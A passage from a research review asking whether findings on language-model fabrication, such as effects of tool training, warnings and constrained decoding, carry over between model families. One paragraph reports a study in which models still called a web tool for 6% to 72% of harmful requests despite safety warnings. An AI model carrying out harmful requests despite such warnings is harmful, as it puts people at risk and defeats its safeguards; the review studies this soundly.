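Older studies come closer to testing models without tools, but they measure accuracy. A fall in *c* could mean more fabrication, more abstention or both.

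*Toolformer* (2023) best supports the hypothesis that this training makes no difference. It trained GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on web text with tool calls inserted, and trained a control version on the same text without the calls. When blocked from starting a call, the tool-trained version answered 46.7% of questions correctly on the trivia set TriviaQA, compared with 45.6% for the control. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the scores were 12.6% and 12.2%. GPT-J had no instruction tuning and probably seldom abstained, so its fabrication rate presumably changed little too. However, blocking the calls also prevented the model from writing a call to a missing tool, which is one of the failures that Yin and colleagues count.

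Accuracy can also fall sharply after tool training. In *CITI*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on API-Bank, a set of tool conversations, and then gave them general tests. The table shows their TriviaQA accuracy, in percent, before and after training either all the weights (full fine-tuning) or only LoRA adapters.

| Starting model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
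|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.8 | 50.1 | 64.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.1 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.2 | 13.5 | 61.5 |

After full fine-tuning, Mistral lost 46 points on TriviaQA and Phi lost none. Mistral's training probably went wrong in general, since its math accuracy also fell from 44.8% to 2.1% and even its tool calls got worse. With LoRA, none of the three models lost more than a point on TriviaQA. The training method can therefore matter as much as the model family, so a report that a model "was fine-tuned on tool data" is incomplete without the method.

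In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer trivia and math questions with access to a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. They then fine-tuned the model on the examples in which it had used a tool and answered correctly. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9% on TriviaQA, from 64.2% to 48.6% on GSM8K and from 38.9% to 37.7% on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, it rose from 34.2% to 35.0%.

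The falls in accuracy probably have more to do with needless tool use than with lost knowledge. The model went from calling a tool on 14.5% of questions to 67.0% on TriviaQA, and from 7.2% to 75.2% on GSM8K. When the team also trained on correct answers that the model had reached without a tool, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on all four datasets. The gain on PopQA is under one point, which is at most a hint that tool training helps with rare facts. The fine-tuned models always had tools available in these tests, so the study doesn't show what they would do without them.

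*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests models with and without a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. Training mainly reduced errors that the tool had caused on questions the models could already answer. This suggests that training can change how well a model performs with tools without changing what it can do alone. However, the study measures accuracy, not fabrication, and both models are from the Qwen line.

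### The missing experiment

To decide between the three hypotheses, researchers would need to apply the same tool training to models from several families and measure how often each one fabricates and abstains without tools, before and after training. No published study appears to have done this. Hao and colleagues trained models from several families but measured accuracy, while Yin and colleagues measured hallucination without tools but applied the tool training to only one model.

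The increase measured on one model can't be added to another model's rate to predict the effect of the same training. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason and then call tools raised its hallucination rate in the no-tool condition by 55.4 percentage points. Adding that increase to Qwen3 8B's 4.1% gives 59.5%, but adding it to Llama 3.1 8B's 62.5% gives an impossible 117.9%.

Multiplying the odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a rate *p*, avoids impossible results. The training multiplied Qwen2.5-7B's odds of hallucinating by about 17. The same multiplier would take Qwen3 8B to about 42% and Llama to about 97%. Both methods reproduce the Qwen2.5-7B result exactly, but they differ by 17 percentage points for Qwen3 8B. There is no data from a second model family to show whether either is right.

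## Does a remedy that works on one model work on others?

Studies of remedies usually report how much the remedy lowers the fabrication rate. That drop can't be larger than the starting rate. A warning that stops all fabrication lowers the rate by 60 points in a model that starts at 60%, but by only 2 points in a model that starts at 2%. A large drop may therefore mostly reflect the tested model's high starting rate. Some remedies also reduce fabrication in one model and increase it in another.

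### One warning, three families

Genome writing means inserting whole genes at a chosen place in a genome. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested in *PEN-STACK* whether models invent the numbers needed to plan such an insertion. They wrote 40 planning goals, each requiring six quantities that only specialized software can compute, such as a safety score for the insertion site. That gives 240 fields per model in each condition. A field counts as fabricated if the model states a value as fact and no tool produced it.

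The table shows the results as percentages of the 240 fields.

| Model | Fabricated, ordinary prompt | Fabricated, with a warning | Fabricated, with tools | Resolved through a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.25 |
| Nemotron 120B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.08 |

The warning, an explicit instruction not to fabricate, worked on all three models. Qwen still fabricated 2.1% of fields after the warning. These were five fields in five different plans, so one plan in eight still contained an invented number. The difference between Qwen and the other two models could be chance (*p* = 0.06), and the result doesn't establish that warnings work less well on small models.

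Ali and colleagues conclude that a warning is not guaranteed to work on every model. They calculate that when the measured fabrication rate is 0%, the true rate could be as high as 1.58%. That calculation treats the 240 fields as independent, although each of the 40 plans supplied six of them. If we count plans instead of fields, up to about 9% of plans could contain a fabrication. Still, the rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero in three model families, which is good evidence that the warning helps on this task.

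The test can't show whether the warning also makes a model abstain when it should answer. Without tools, abstaining was the right response to every field, so a model that refused everything because of the warning would get a perfect score.

### Why forced answers hide differences

The three starting rates are so close mainly because the ordinary prompt told the models to fill in all six fields, so the rates mostly measure whether a model follows that instruction. Of the ten fields that Haiku and Qwen did not fabricate, eight contained a place label where the plan needed a numerical coordinate, and Qwen omitted the other two. Neither model admitted ignorance in any of the ten.

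On Roig's trap questions, which let a model reply that the documents don't contain the answer, fabrication rates ranged from about 1% to 78%. A test that pushes every model's rate to nearly 100% can't reveal these differences. It also makes an effective remedy look equally useful for every model; here the rates fell by 95 to 100 points. A developer whose prompt lets the model leave gaps may start from a much lower rate and gain much less.

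The PEN-STACK tool layer prevents fabrication differently. Its software copies every number from a tool's result and marks a value as unknown if no tool can supply it. Invented numbers cannot enter the plan, so the fabrication rate is zero by construction, whichever model is connected.

How much of the plan gets filled in still depends on the model. In the tested set-up, the tools could supply numbers for only four of the six quantities, or 160 fields across the 40 goals. Nemotron obtained numbers for 142 of these fields, Haiku for 129 and Qwen for 49. Nemotron got all four numbers for 34 goals, and Qwen for only one. Someone who picked the small Qwen model to save money would get plans that contain no invented numbers but are mostly empty. Each model also answered two or three goals in prose without calling any tool, and these answers passed the check because they contained no numbers to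 verify.

### Forms with no room for "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the question the same and changed only the answer format to isolate its effect. Thirteen models received a social-media post with its like and reply counts, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people were reacting. The honest answer was that the post gave no evidence of this.

The models answered in prose and in two versions of JSON, a text format made of named fields. One version let the model mark any field as unknown, while the other required a value in every field, including a sentiment chosen from a fixed list. The table gives the fabrication rates in percent, sorted from the lowest prose rate to the highest. Each cell has 40 trials, except Opus 4.8's two JSON cells, which have 53 each.

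| Model | Prose | JSON with an "unknown" option | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
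| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When values were required, ten of the 13 models fabricated every time. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 0.8B had the same fabrication rate in that condition, although in prose GPT-5.5 fabricated only once in 40 trials and Qwen3.5 0.8B almost always did.

Adding an "unknown" option to the form lowered GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to 0%. It lowered Gemma 4 26B's rate by 40 percentage points and Gemma 4 e4B's by 8, but made no difference to six of the nine open-weight models. It raised Haiku's rate from 0% to 58%. Haiku had refused to fill in the stricter form in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Once the form had an "unknown" option, Haiku often filled it in with made-up contents.

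Whether Haiku refuses depends heavily on the task, since it filled in almost every field of the genome plans with invented values. When it does refuse, software that expects JSON fails because it receives an explanation instead.

Moving from prose to the form with the option lowered the larger Gemma model's fabrication rate from 88% to 60% but raised the smaller one's from 65% to 92%. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the two forms, because a language model scored the prose and a program scored the JSON.

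In a second test, with 20 trials per format, the models had to summarize a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. As before, GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in prose or with the option, but fabricated in every trial with required values. In all 20 of those trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in that free-text field that no quote was available. The three Claude models fabricated nothing in any format, even though Sonnet had made up the crowd's reaction 90% of the time. So a remedy's benefit on one task may not predict its benefit on another, even for the same model.

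### Warnings that only some models follow

Usman also tried instructing models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut the fabrication rate from 39% to 4%. With the required form, it cut Phi-4's rate from 100% to 0% but had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Each model had only ten trials, but Phi-4's drop from ten fabrications to none is too large to be chance.

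The warning in the genome study worked on every model. One likely reason its results differ from Usman's is that models in the genome study could abstain in any field, while Usman's required form had no valid way to abstain. (Phi-4 left every field empty, which broke the form's rules.) A warning may work only if the answer format lets the model follow it.

The same wording can even have opposite effects on different models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how often seven open-weight models called a web-page tool for harmful requests. Compared with a neutral phrase, a phrase naming the requested action lowered tool calling by 19 points on average and by 40.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, but raised it by 6.1 points in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B seldom called the tool even with the neutral phrase, so its rate had little room to fall.

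Nawal and colleagues also tested safety warnings in the system prompt and in the tool's description. The warnings reduced such calls by an average of 14.2 points in six models. With both warnings, the models still called the tool for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. These are rates of tool calling rather than fabrication, but a single-model study of either could produce a result that doesn't hold for other models.

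### How constrained decoding can remove a "no"

Developers can enforce a format instead of asking for it. Under constrained decoding, the model first computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual. Software then works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The model picks from what remains, and the process repeats for the next token:

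new probability of an allowed token = its old probability / *Z*

Here *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. A common use is to allow only the names of the available tools, which prevents the model from calling a tool that doesn't exist.

Suppose a user asks a legal question and the model's only tool reports the weather. The table gives invented probabilities, in percent, for how the reply begins. For simplicity, each tool name is a single token.

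| Start of the reply | No constraint | Tool names only | Tool names or "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" (as in "There is no suitable tool, so None") | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| "None" | 15 | 0 | 37.5 |
| The weather tool's name | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Anything else | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When its output is unconstrained, the model declines 70% of the time. Restricting its output to a list of tool names makes declining impossible. Adding "None" to the list lets the model decline again, but it does so only 37.5% of the time, because it usually declined in a full sentence and the software blocks the first word of that sentence.

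Allowing models to answer "unknown" wasn't enough in Usman's test either. Five open-weight models fabricated in every trial under constrained decoding that included the option. They never used it for the crowd's sentiment, themes or typical reaction. Two of them used it 12 times in total for how controversial the post was, after inventing answers for the other fields.

### Better tool choice, mixed results for declining

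In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four small models a list of tool names that also included "None". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks. RoTBench tests whether a model picks the right tool, and the reliability part of MetaTool tests whether it declines when no tool fits.

| Model | Right tool, free | Right tool, constrained | Correct declines, free | Correct declines, constrained |
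|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 66.2 |

The constraint improved tool choice for all four models, by 7 to 53 points. Its effect on declining to name a tool when none fits ranged from a 23-point loss for Qwen2.5-3B to a 29-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B. Lee and colleagues suggest that the list pushes models toward naming a tool even when none fits. That would explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, but not the gains for both Llama models.

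The starting scores fit the pattern better. The model with the highest starting score on declining lost the most, and the one with the lowest gained the most. Gains in tool choice also tended to be larger for models that started lower. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and random error in the starting scores produces some of this relationship by itself. But the results show that a study's conclusion about the constraint could depend on which model it used.

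### Separating the list from the length limit

A constraint on what a model can write usually also determines where its answer ends. To separate these two effects, Lee (2026) gave models the same prompt in three conditions in *Repair, Not Improvement*. In the first, the model could write freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the model was still limited to one line and could write only one of ten tool names or "None".

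The study used 200 requests, in English and Korean, that no listed tool could handle. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a model correctly declined them.

| Model and language | Stopping after one line | Adding the list | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
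| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

For the smallest model in Korean, a simple before-and-after test would show almost no effect, even though the length limit and the list each changed the score by about 20 points. The combination clearly reduced correct declines in four of the six rows and clearly increased them in none.

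The list did turn 698 wrong replies into correct declines, but 545 of those replies had contained no readable answer. Lee therefore concludes that the list makes output readable without improving the model's judgment.

When one of the tools did fit, the combination raised accuracy in all six cases, by 10 to 63 points. Much of the largest gains may come from the scoring, which rejected any answer that named two or more tools. A model has more chances to name a second tool in a long explanation, and for Qwen3-4B in English, the length limit alone accounted for 54 of the 60 points gained.

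An analysis that Lee hadn't planned also supports the idea that blocked phrasing matters. The share of the first token's probability that the list blocked strongly predicted the harm to a reply when it was above about 48%, but not when it was lower. Lee ran all three conditions in full only on Qwen3 models, so we can't tell from this study how the length limit and the list together affect other model families.

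### When a format blocks every tool call

A format meant for the final answer can also stop a model from using tools. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave seven models business research tasks that needed a tool such as web search. Without a required format, all seven models called tools in every run. With a required JSON format, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while the closed GPT-5.4-mini still did in every run. Each model had only five runs per condition.

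Li and colleagues found the cause in Qwen models, which open a tool call with an angle bracket. A JSON object has to start with a curly brace, so the software blocks the angle bracket and the call can't begin. Neither further training nor a setting that requires a tool call helped, because the software blocks the bracket after the model has computed its probabilities.

The contrast between open and closed models is hard to interpret because OpenAI's servers may handle tool calls and final answers separately. If so, the difference would come from the harness rather than the model. Li and colleagues restored tool use by letting the model call its tools first and enforcing the format only on the final answer.

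When the models lost their tools, GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty fields, whereas Qwen3.5-122B sometimes filled them with invented search results. The same fault in the harness could therefore produce a high fabrication rate for one model and a low rate for another.

### The argument that constraints do no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that enforcing a format doesn't hurt a model if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof starts from the rescaling step. If the constraint allows the correct answer, then at every token the software divides that answer's probability by *Z*, which is never more than 1:

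new probability of the correct answer = old probability / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … )

The probability of the correct answer therefore cannot fall. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons that changed the prompt or format along with the constraint. They tested eleven open-weight models from four families on math problems and letter puzzles. In one comparison, six smaller Qwen models wrote out reasoning for the letter puzzles, and a larger Qwen model extracted the answers from it. Constraining the extracted answers raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

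Earlier work that Lee discusses supports the same conclusion. In that work, asking models for JSON lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only another 1.6. But the work explicitly left out function calling, and Nguyen and colleagues' tests include no questions that a model should decline.

The proof also holds only if the constraint allows the correct answer, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. This condition fails when no tool fits and the list of tool names doesn't include "None". It also fails with Usman's required form and with a JSON format that blocks a necessary tool call.

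Lee's results seem harder to reconcile with the proof, because that list included "None" and the prompt never changed. The discrepancy probably arises because the proof assumes a single correct wording, whereas Lee's scorer accepted any reply that gave "None" before naming a tool. A model could therefore decline correctly in many ways, and the list blocked all but one. In the weather example, the list raises the probability of the bare word "None" from 15% to 37.5%, as the proof requires, but lowers the total probability of declining from 70% to 37.5%.

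If this explanation is right, the harm from a constraint depends on how a model usually phrases a refusal. The constraint could make a model that prefers full sentences much worse at declining, but it wouldn't harm one that already replies with a bare "None". Differences in phrasing might also help explain why the same kind of list made Qwen2.5-3B worse at declining and both Llama models better, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

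## Which findings carry over from one model to another?

Fabrication rates, rankings and remedies all change between models, but research on a single model can still produce results that hold more widely. The best case for such research rests on three claims. One model is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Because the weights are fixed, a researcher can change one thing at a time and so find the cause. And an effect found this way may have the same direction in other models, even if its size differs.

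The existence claim is true but supports little else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool result in Yin and colleagues' study but never did so in Gurram's test, so a proven failure may not appear even in the same model under other conditions. The claims about causes and directions need evidence from more models, and one finding from 2024 has been followed up in this way.

### Teaching a model new facts

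In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned one model from Google's PaLM 2 line on questions and answers. Some answers were facts the model could already give, and others were new to it. As the model learned the new facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could answer before. They warned that other models might behave differently.

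Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Gekhman worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it covers two new model families.

The team first asked the model each question using 20 different prompts. A fact counted as known if the model got it right every time, and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that weren't in the training data. A hallucination here means a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before this training.

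In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78.0% as it learned the new facts. After training on known facts alone, accuracy was 95.8%. The two larger models ended with 85–86% accuracy, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

The effect went in the same direction in all three models. With new facts, the small Qwen lost about 18 points and the larger models lost 11 or 12. These drops agree much more closely than fabrication rates usually do. The 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama gave nearly the same result, while the two Qwens differed. Size may therefore matter more than family here, though three models are too few to establish that.

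The training data also affect the size of the drop. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary instruction data instead of lists of facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak and ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

One remedy transferred well. It saves a copy of the model early in training and penalizes the model if its output probabilities later move away from the copy's. With this penalty, the small Qwen fell 2 points from its peak instead of about 15, and the larger models stayed within 2 or 3 points of the accuracy they reached when trained only on known facts. A second remedy, training only the attention layers (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens), seems to have transferred less well. It worked on the small Qwen, but for the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report having to restrict training to a single component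 of those layers.

### Two explanations from the same small model

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause. New facts might use up the model's storage capacity, training on answers the model doesn't know might teach it to guess, or each new fact might disturb stored facts about similar things.

To separate these explanations, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about places with codes, although the model learned both sets completely. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

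Their mathematical account treats the model's memory as a set of links between names and answers. Learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer for a stored name by roughly this amount:

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names

The overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of the names are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more inclined to place Milan in Greece, while learning the same about a code hardly affects where it places Milan.

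This is good evidence against the storage explanation, since the codes took up as much room as the names. It is weaker evidence against the guessing explanation, because all the test questions were about facts the model had known. The test therefore couldn't show whether training had made the model more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer, which is closer to fabrication in the narrow sense.

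Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), an independent team, reached a different explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained the model on some of these people, so they knew which facts were new in later training. When every later training example about one attribute, such as university, was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for the people it was first trained on fell by more than half.

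Dang and colleagues found that the mix of new and known facts within each kind of fact matters more than the overall share of new facts, to which Gekhman and colleagues had linked the damage. A few new facts about universities did little harm alongside known facts about universities, but serious harm without them. The team traced the errors to a change in attention, as the model trained on new facts gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words of the question.

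Both explanations could be partly right. Both teams did most of their work on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a difference between model families can't be the reason they disagree, and testing a second family wouldn't resolve this dispute. Working on one model lets researchers test a mechanism precisely, but they may still disagree about what the mechanism is.

### Training on scientific papers

Science models offer another test of whether the direction of an effect carries over, because several developers have fine-tuned general models on scientific text. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then supplied references for it.

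The table shows average scores for the general model and then the science model, and higher scores are better. Factual precision is the share of claims that a survey article on the concept supports, with a penalty for very short answers.

| General model → science model | Citation score | Factual precision | Citations per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar | 0.400 → 0.327 | 0.650 → 0.628 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
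| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM | 0.250 → 0.212 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM | 0.323 → 0.278 | 0.667 → 0.604 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base | 0.274 → 0.164 | 0.671 → 0.605 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base | 0.373 → 0.231 | 0.660 → 0.608 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.627 → 0.632 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu | 0.300 → 0.177 | 0.656 → 0.655 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

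The citation score fell in all seven pairs, but it isn't a fabrication rate. If a model gives *n* citations and *v* of them exist, the score combines two numbers:

precision = *v*/*n*  recall = *v*/5, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of citations across all models. A model that gives two citations, both real, scores 0.57, while a model that gives ten, half of them invented, scores 0.67. Every science model gave fewer citations than its general counterpart, so some of the drop in scores comes from the smaller number of citations. The 14B Qwen pair is the clearest case of worse citations, because the number of citations hardly changed and the score still dropped.

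Factual precision fell in the Llama pair and all four Qwen pairs but stayed about the same in the two Tulu pairs. This difference could come from the model family or from the training method, which also varied. SciLitLLM and S1-Base, which had the largest falls, both started from Qwen models and were trained further on raw scientific text as well as on example answers. OpenScholar and SciTulu were trained only on example answers.

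The factual scores may also be unreliable. On 958 claims, the precision measure agreed with human reviewers barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second measure, which checks claims against web pages, scored OpenScholar above Llama, reversing their order.

Among other effects, those of the deployment prompt that Sethi and colleagues tested and of the reasoning versions in *The Reasoning Trap* kept the same direction across models, but the effect of restricting models to a list of tool names did not. Effects that depend on how a model words its answer may be the most likely to reverse.

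### Do models fail on the same questions?

The same questions may be difficult for models that fabricate at different rates. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) gave 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, and human annotators marked the answers. The share of answers with a factual hallucination ranged from 25.15% for GPT-5 to 85.01% for Noon, an Arabic model.

The researchers then measured how much the questions that triggered hallucinations overlapped between pairs of models. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen3 models, 66.8% for two Grok models, 65.8% for two DeepSeek models and 61.6% for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

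The Qwen figure is the highest, but the Claude models' 61.6% is the strongest evidence of shared weaknesses within a family. The Qwen models each hallucinated on about 60% of the questions, so they would share many errors by chance. If their errors were unrelated, about 60% of one model's hallucinations would still fall on questions the other got wrong, and the two would overlap on about 43% of the questions that either got wrong. The Claude models hallucinated on only about a third of the questions, so the same two chance figures are about 34% and 21%, both far below 61.6%.

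The questions GPT-5 got wrong often overlapped by less than 35% with those that most other models got wrong. Alansari and Luqman take this as a sign that GPT-5 fails on more distinct questions, but its low hallucination rate may explain much of the low overlap. Even if GPT-5 had failed only on questions that the larger Qwen3 model also failed on, the two would share only about 42% of the questions that either got wrong.

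The researchers kept many of the questions because they had made several models hallucinate, so the overlaps are larger than they would be in ordinary use. Still, every model had trouble with questions that contained a false premise or invited confusion between similar things, and the least trouble with plain factual questions.

### Shared names in Rust code

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, looked at whether different models invent the same crate names. Crates are packages in the programming language Rust. Six models wrote programs for 2,794 tasks, and the researchers extracted the crate names. The share of names that didn't exist ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

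Roughly half of the errors involved real modules, such as the standard library's "thread", that the researchers counted as wrongly used crates. Of the distinct module names, 55.05% came from more than one model, compared with only 25.42% of the other names. Confusion about how a language works may therefore carry over between models better than outright invention does.

However, the scoring may have created some of this pattern. The software took the word before a double colon as a crate name, but in correct Rust code that word can also be an imported module, as in thread::spawn. Zheng and colleagues describe no check for such imports. Five of the ten most common "crates", including "ttcplistener" and "thashset", are standard Rust names with an extra "t" in front, which looks like the remains of a tab character. Another example, "myenum", looks like a name defined in the program itself. Different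 models would choose different names of that kind, so the 25.42% may be weak evidence about invented packages.

The study also failed to reproduce some effects from earlier work, though the same caution applies to these results. Research that Zheng and colleagues cite found that higher temperatures often raised package hallucination in Python and JavaScript, but the study found no consistent effect of temperature in Rust. Model size had no consistent effect either. The rates for six Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters were all between 18.78% and 21.62%, whereas larger models did better in the tests by Dasu and colleagues.

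### The same wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers multiple-choice questions. It uses the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with about 13% for random picks among the wrong options. On the smaller leaderboard, which has three wrong options per question, they chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks.

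Even unrelated models can agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of errors, another 20% and the third 10%. Two unrelated models would then agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong. So the 60% alone doesn't prove the models have a common origin.

On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher between models from the same developer and about 8 points higher between models with the same architecture. Models that share neither therefore still show most of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture.

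*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since an unexpected result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared training text is a likely cause, because developers draw on much of the same public web. Zheng and colleagues found that 38.9% of the frequent non-module names they examined also exist in other languages or systems, such as "winuser" from Windows. Distillation could also pass errors on, since the smaller model learns to imitate the larger model's mistakes. None of these studies separates the two causes.

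Direct descent has the clearest effect on whether two models make the same errors. When a Llama 3.2 model that reads images and the related Llama 3.1 text model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different developers therefore may not make independent errors.

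Shared errors can also distort the scoring. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

These results suggest that when one model gets a question wrong, another often will too. They don't show that two models asked for a reference would invent the same one. A multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers and usually no way to abstain, while a model writing free text can invent countless different references.

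### Why theory predicts some fabrication but no particular rate

Kalai and co-authors (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors from any base model. They link writing to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in telling true from false − correction terms

Some facts follow no pattern: knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another person's. For such facts, the theory ties a base model's error rate to the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated (roughly, that they match how often it is right).

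The theory also covers later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

Both arguments apply across model families, but neither determines a model's fabrication rate. The first gives only a minimum rate, which depends on the questions and on training text that developers seldom publish. It also applies to base models, while most people use models that have been trained further and can learn to abstain. For example, a system that answered only from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate.

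The pressure to guess doesn't produce the same fabrication rate in every model either. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored far apart on the Artificial Analysis test. The theory explains why researchers should look for fabrication in every new model, but they have to test each model to find out how often it fabricates.

### How well each kind of finding has transferred

| Kind of finding | Evidence from other models | Transfer |
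|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | One case proves it, but Gurram's rates ran from 0% to 42.5% | Proof needs no second model, but predicts little |
| New facts damage old ones | Same direction in three models from two families (Kaplan and colleagues) | Good for direction, fair for size |
| Why new facts do damage | Two explanations, both mainly from Qwen2.5-1.5B | Uncertain |
| Penalizing drift from an earlier copy limits the damage | Worked on all three models | Good |
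| Scientific training lowers citation scores | Seven of seven pairs (Abu Ahmad and colleagues) | Good for direction, but the score also counts quantity |
| Scientific training lowers factual precision | Five of seven pairs, with a weak measure | Mixed |
| Which questions cause errors | Large overlaps within families (Alansari and Luqman) | Fair, best within a family |
| Which wrong answer a model gives | Agreement of 42% and 60% in multiple choice (Kim and colleagues) | Fair in multiple choice, unknown for free text |
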